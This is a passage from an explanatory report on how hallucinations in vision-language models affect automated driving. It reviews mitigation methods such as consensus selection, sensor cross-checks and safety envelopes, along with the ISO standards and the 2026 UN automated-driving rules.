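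VEA usually added less than a second to the model's response time, but it added about 1.3 seconds for Qwen and 3 seconds for DriveFusionQA on the distance questions. At 50 km/h a car covers 42 metres in 3 seconds. That delay doesn't matter for labelling recorded scenes, but it rules the method out for emergency braking.

### Choosing the most typical description

Another approach filters the model's output without changing the model. *A Low-Rank Method for Vision Language Model Hallucination Mitigation in Autonomous Driving* (Long, Guo and colleagues, 2025) starts with ten descriptions of the same scene from three small models. A separate program turns each description into a list of 1,024 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The lists form the rows of a matrix $M$.

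A standard technique called singular value decomposition then finds a simpler matrix $R$, built from as few shared patterns as possible while keeping 95% of the variation in $M$. The method treats $R$ as the consensus. The score of description $i$ is its distance from that consensus:

$$h_i=\lVert M_i-R_i\rVert$$

The method picks the description with the lowest score. It doesn't look at the image again or need access to the models' internals.

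Long and colleagues tested it on 300 nuScenes images, which they shrank to cause more errors. They used GPT-4o to check every sentence against the image and the dataset's labels, and people reviewed the results. They compared the method with debate, in which each model revises its description twice after reading the others'.

| Method | Final description free of hallucination | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|
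| One description, no selection | 71–80% | Not reported |
| Selection from ten by the same model | 73–81% | Not reported |
| Debate among three models | 79–82% | 1.7–2.6 s |
| Selection from ten by three models | 87% | 0.84 s |

LLaVA, the best single model, avoided hallucination 80% of the time, and pooling three models improved on that by seven percentage points. The chosen description still contained a hallucination in about 39 of the 300 scenes. Long and colleagues call the method practical for real-time driving, but a car at 50 km/h travels nearly 12 metres in 0.84 seconds. The method could suit an advisory system that comments on the scene every second or so.

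The score measures how unusual a description is, which is only loosely related to whether it is true. In one published example, two descriptions by Qwen are identical except that one has "street scene" where the other has "street", yet their scores are 0.086 and 0.058. The method also always selects a description, even when all ten are bad, whereas the security planner described earlier can abstain. If one description mentions a cyclist that the other nine missed, the mention makes it less typical and therefore less likely to be selected.

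### When the samples share an error

Comparing samples works if their errors are independent. If each of ten descriptions independently has a 10% chance of reporting the same imaginary pedestrian, a majority will report it in about one scene in 6,800. Now suppose the errors come from advertisements with life-size photographs of people, which appear in 10% of scenes and fool every model. Each description is still wrong 10% of the time, but so is the majority, and because all the samples agree, comparing them doesn't reveal the error.

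Long and colleagues acknowledge that neither their method nor debate can correct an object that all the models hallucinate. Their results also suggest that one model's descriptions may repeat the same errors, since choosing among ten of LLaVA's own raised its share of clean descriptions by only one percentage point. Using different models helps if they make different mistakes, but in the tests described earlier, current models often failed a visual task for the same reason.

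A monitor can instead compare a model's stated reason with its planned path. In the cases Yu and colleagues reviewed where the explanation was sound, braking at every mismatch would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths, but it would also have caused 19 needless interventions. People judged those mismatches by hand, and software would have to do so in a fraction of a second.

### A second planner with its own evidence

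In the dual-system design described earlier, a conventional planner needs its own evidence to reject a language model's false report. That evidence can come from other sensors and maps, which each expose different errors.

| Source | Error it can expose | Error it cannot expose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar | A pedestrian reported in an empty lane | The wrong colour for a traffic light | Fog, rain and snow scatter its pulses |
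| Radar | A claim that the car ahead is braking | A misread sign | It can confuse a stopped car with a bridge or barrier |
| Detailed map | A turn that doesn't exist | A missing or invented pedestrian | Roadworks and new streets may be missing |

Long and colleagues warn that keeping maps current takes a lot of work and that gaps are inevitable, especially in unusual situations. Developers wanted a language model for those same situations. Sensors can also fail together, because bad weather weakens cameras, lidar and radar at once. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving Perception* (Sathyam and Li, 2025), a survey from the robotaxi company Zoox, therefore lists coping with partial sensor failure among four core requirements.

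Engineers also have to decide what the car does when its sources disagree. Suppose a language model misses 5% of pedestrians and invents one in 1% of empty scenes, while a lidar detector misses 2% and invents one in 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the two simplest rules give these results:

| Rule | Pedestrians missed | Needless braking in empty scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either reports a pedestrian | 0.1% | 1.1% |
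| Brake only if both do | 6.9% | 0.001% |

Requiring the lidar and the language model to agree before the car brakes almost eliminates phantom braking, but the car then misses more pedestrians than it would with lidar alone. Braking when either one reports an obstacle protects pedestrians, but the language model's hallucinations then trigger braking too. A compromise is to slow gently on one report and brake hard when a second source confirms it. The car then reacts late to a real pedestrian whom only one source has detected.

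### When language helps a planner

Designers also have to choose the form in which the planner receives a language model's output. Greer, Keskar and colleagues tried three forms in *Vision and Language* (February 2026).

In the first experiment, Greer and colleagues used two image models, CLIP and DINOv2, to summarise each scene as lists of numbers, and fed both summaries to a planner trained on Waymo's driving data. The planner performed worse. Its average distance from the recorded path over three seconds rose from 1.42 to 2.01 metres, and a score based on human ratings fell from 7.34 to 6.79. Greer and colleagues suggest that the summaries convey what kind of scene it is but not where things are, which a planner needs. Because they added both summaries at once, the result doesn't show which one worsened performance.

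The second experiment gave a planning model a written instruction, like one a passenger might give a taxi driver. Here language seemed to help a great deal.

| | Average error, all scenes | Without about 20 extreme scenes |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 6,201 m | 2.88 m |
| With instruction, average wording | 79 m | 2.93 m |
| With instruction, best wording for each scene | 10 m | 2.73 m |

The average of 6,201 metres comes from a few absurd paths, and instructions prevented most of them. But no car can stray by kilometres in a few seconds, so a conventional planner could reject such paths with a simple speed limit. In ordinary scenes, an instruction with average wording made the path slightly worse. The people who wrote the instructions had also seen what the human driver did, so their instructions gave the model part of the answer. Individual cases are more convincing evidence. In one,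 an instruction to stop at the curb kept the planned path out of a crosswalk. Greer and colleagues caution that if a planner gives too much weight to words like "stop", the car may hesitate, block junctions or get hit from behind.

The third experiment used CLIP as an alarm for unusual hazards, such as animals or debris. The alarm sounded when an image resembled "hazard on the road" more than "normal driving scene". The best version required both a general hazard match and a specific one, such as an animal. It raised an alarm in 92% of clips with a hazard and in 30% of ordinary clips. Half the test footage showed hazards. If only one clip in 100 showed a hazard, 3% of the alarms would be real, so an automatic braking system could not rely on them. The alarm might still justify a closer look by other sensors. Its accuracy also depended on phrasing. A different pair of phrases for roadworks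 cut the detection score from 0.56 to 0.31.

### Letting the model set only the safety limits

*VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that restricts the language model much further. Every two seconds, the model uses the front-camera image to fill in four fields: road surface (dry, wet or snow), weather, time of day and artificial lighting. It can't propose a path or report a pedestrian. A fixed table converts its answers into two numbers, the grip $\mu$ between tyres and road and an index of visibility.

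These numbers define a safety envelope, the set of steering and braking commands that the car may use. One limit comes from the physics of tyres:

$$\sqrt{a_x^2+a_y^2}\le\mu g$$

Here $a_x$ is the acceleration from braking or speeding up, $a_y$ is the sideways acceleration in a curve, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. Braking and steering share the same grip, so a car that uses most of it in a curve has little left for stopping. Two other limits keep the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the car ahead, and that distance grows as visibility falls. An ordinary controller then chooses the best command inside the envelope 20 times a second, without ever waiting for the language model.

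Yang and colleagues ran 198 trials in the CARLA simulator. In the hardest 54, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop. A trial counted as a success if the test car stopped at a safe distance without leaving its lane.

| Controller | Successes, all conditions | Successes on snow |
|---|---|---|
| No safety envelope | 28 of 54 | 1 of 18 |
| Language model adjusts speed and distance | 41 of 54 | 9 of 18 |
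| Envelope that always assumes a dry road and clear view | 44 of 54 | 9 of 18 |
| VLM-CASE | 54 of 54 | 18 of 18 |

The envelope works only if the road is labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues did not test false labels, but the controller that always assumes a dry road shows what a false label could do. On snow, it left the lane in 12 of 18 runs even with no other car around. The stopping distance from speed $v$ is about $v^2/(2\mu g)$. At 90 km/h, that is 40 metres with the dry-road friction coefficient of 0.8 and 159 metres with the snow coefficient of 0.2. If a model labels snow as dry, the system therefore underestimates its stopping distance at that speed by about 120 metres, while every command still satisfies the envelope.

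The opposite error, a false report of snow, could slow the car by about a quarter. In trials without a car ahead, VLM-CASE averaged 59 km/h on dry roads and 44 km/h on snow. On a fast road, slowing that much could surprise the driver behind.

Training made false labels rare in the simulator. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model got all four fields right in 42.5% of images before training on the task and 98.3% afterwards. It still got the road surface wrong in 0.6% of images, or about ten times an hour at one image every two seconds. Real roads will be harder, and the model has no label for ice and cannot answer "unknown". Each label also takes 1.2 seconds to produce and stays in use until the next one arrives, so a car at 90 km/h can travel 80 metres on a label that is about three seconds old.

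VLM-CASE greatly limits how a hallucination can affect the car, since the language model has no field in which to enter an invented pedestrian. It also gives up most of what developers want from a language model, such as understanding a worker's hand signals. It doesn't protect against objects that other systems miss. If the sensors detect no car ahead, the controller stops maintaining a following distance.

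### Standards for hazards without a fault

ISO 26262, the international standard for traditional vehicle safety engineering, covers hazards caused by faults in electronics and software, such as a short circuit in a brake controller. A hallucination often involves no such fault. The camera can work and the computer can run the model correctly, yet the model may still identify a photograph of a person as a real person.

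ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise because a function is not good enough for the situation, or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Engineers call the subject SOTIF, for "safety of the intended functionality". The manufacturer has to identify triggering conditions, such as low sun or a life-size photograph of a pedestrian, and show by analysis and testing that the car handles them acceptably. The manufacturer must also argue that the remaining risk from conditions nobody thought of is low enough, and keep watching for new ones once the cars are in use. The standard applies to both driver assistance and full automation. It excludes deliberate attacks, so a poster designed to fool the car's cameras falls under cybersecurity standards.

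The list of triggering conditions is especially hard to complete for a language model, because a small change in wording or background can change the output. Road testing can bound the remaining risk, but only slowly. To show with 95% confidence that a car brakes dangerously for imaginary objects less than once per million kilometres, a manufacturer needs to drive about three million kilometres without a single case. If the manufacturer then updates the model, it needs a reason to believe that the earlier test results still apply.

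ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the component, evidence that the training and test data suit those requirements, tests of the trained model, monitoring in use, and an argument that connects the evidence. The data requirements could help with the false explanations from automatic labelling described earlier, because a manufacturer would have to justify the quality of its labels.

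Both standards are broad enough to cover a VLA planner, but neither sets a maximum hallucination rate or prescribes a test for hallucination. They are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules have two legal forms with the same technical content, according to AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve each type of vehicle and recognise one another's approvals. The global technical regulation is for countries to write into their own law and also suits those, such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

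The manufacturer has to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. It does this mainly through a safety case, which Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes as a documented set of claims, arguments and supporting evidence. For example, a manufacturer might claim that its car does not brake hard for imaginary objects, argue that the car needs lidar confirmation before it brakes hard, and support this with road data. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and the manufacturer has to keep monitoring the cars after they go on sale. The draft UN rules rely more on this material than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

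This approach suits language models in one respect, because developers could train a model specifically to pass a fixed set of test scenes. But it depends heavily on the skill of the authority that reviews the safety case. A reviewer who accepts accuracy on driving questions as evidence could approve a model that makes little use of the image.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a proposed amendment that would require manufacturers to describe how the driving system responds to failures, including its use of redundancy and diverse systems. Another would require them to document the limits of their simulators. If a person who is supposed to take over fails to respond, the car must bring itself to a safe state. Cars must also record safety-relevant data, which could help investigators identify a hallucination if the record includes the model's output.

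Siddartha Khastgir, a researcher in automated driving, calls the UN's rules for automated vehicles "technology neutral" in University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026). The rules therefore cover a vision-language-action (VLA) planner when it is part of an automated driving system, but they set no special requirements for it. They don't cover driver assistance, so they would not require a safety case for the same model steering a Level 2 car.

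### What applies in late 2026

The UN rules are not yet in force. An official told AFP that he expected them to take effect in January 2027, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. Until then, manufacturers work under older, narrower rules.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it cover a VLA planner? |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 157 | In force since 2021 | Only in Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane |
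| UN Regulation No. 171 | In force since 2024 | Yes, in Level 2 driver assistance |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | In force since 2022 | Yes, without naming it |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | Adopted, not yet in force | Yes, at Level 3 and above |
| China's standard for automated driving | Awaiting approval in June 2026 | Yes, at Levels 3 and 4 |

*China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that China's planned mandatory standard will include more detailed technical requirements than the UN text. The standard also introduces standardised test scenarios, according to *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026). Fixed scenarios make results easier to compare between manufacturers, but a model can pass them and still hallucinate in other situations.

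Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a benchmark similar to the UN's, a careful and competent human driver, but the government is still putting the full approval system in place. In the United States, federal law does not require driving systems to be approved before sale, but the regulator, NHTSA, can order a recall if it finds a safety defect. Some states also require permits for driverless cars. NHTSA sought views on the draft global regulation in its *Notice and Request for Comment*, partly to inform possible domestic action.

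In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA supports the UN rules but describes them as the beginning of an evolving framework. The working group responsible for the rules meets in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, its agenda includes SOTIF assessments and "end-to-end systems", the category that VLA planners belong to.
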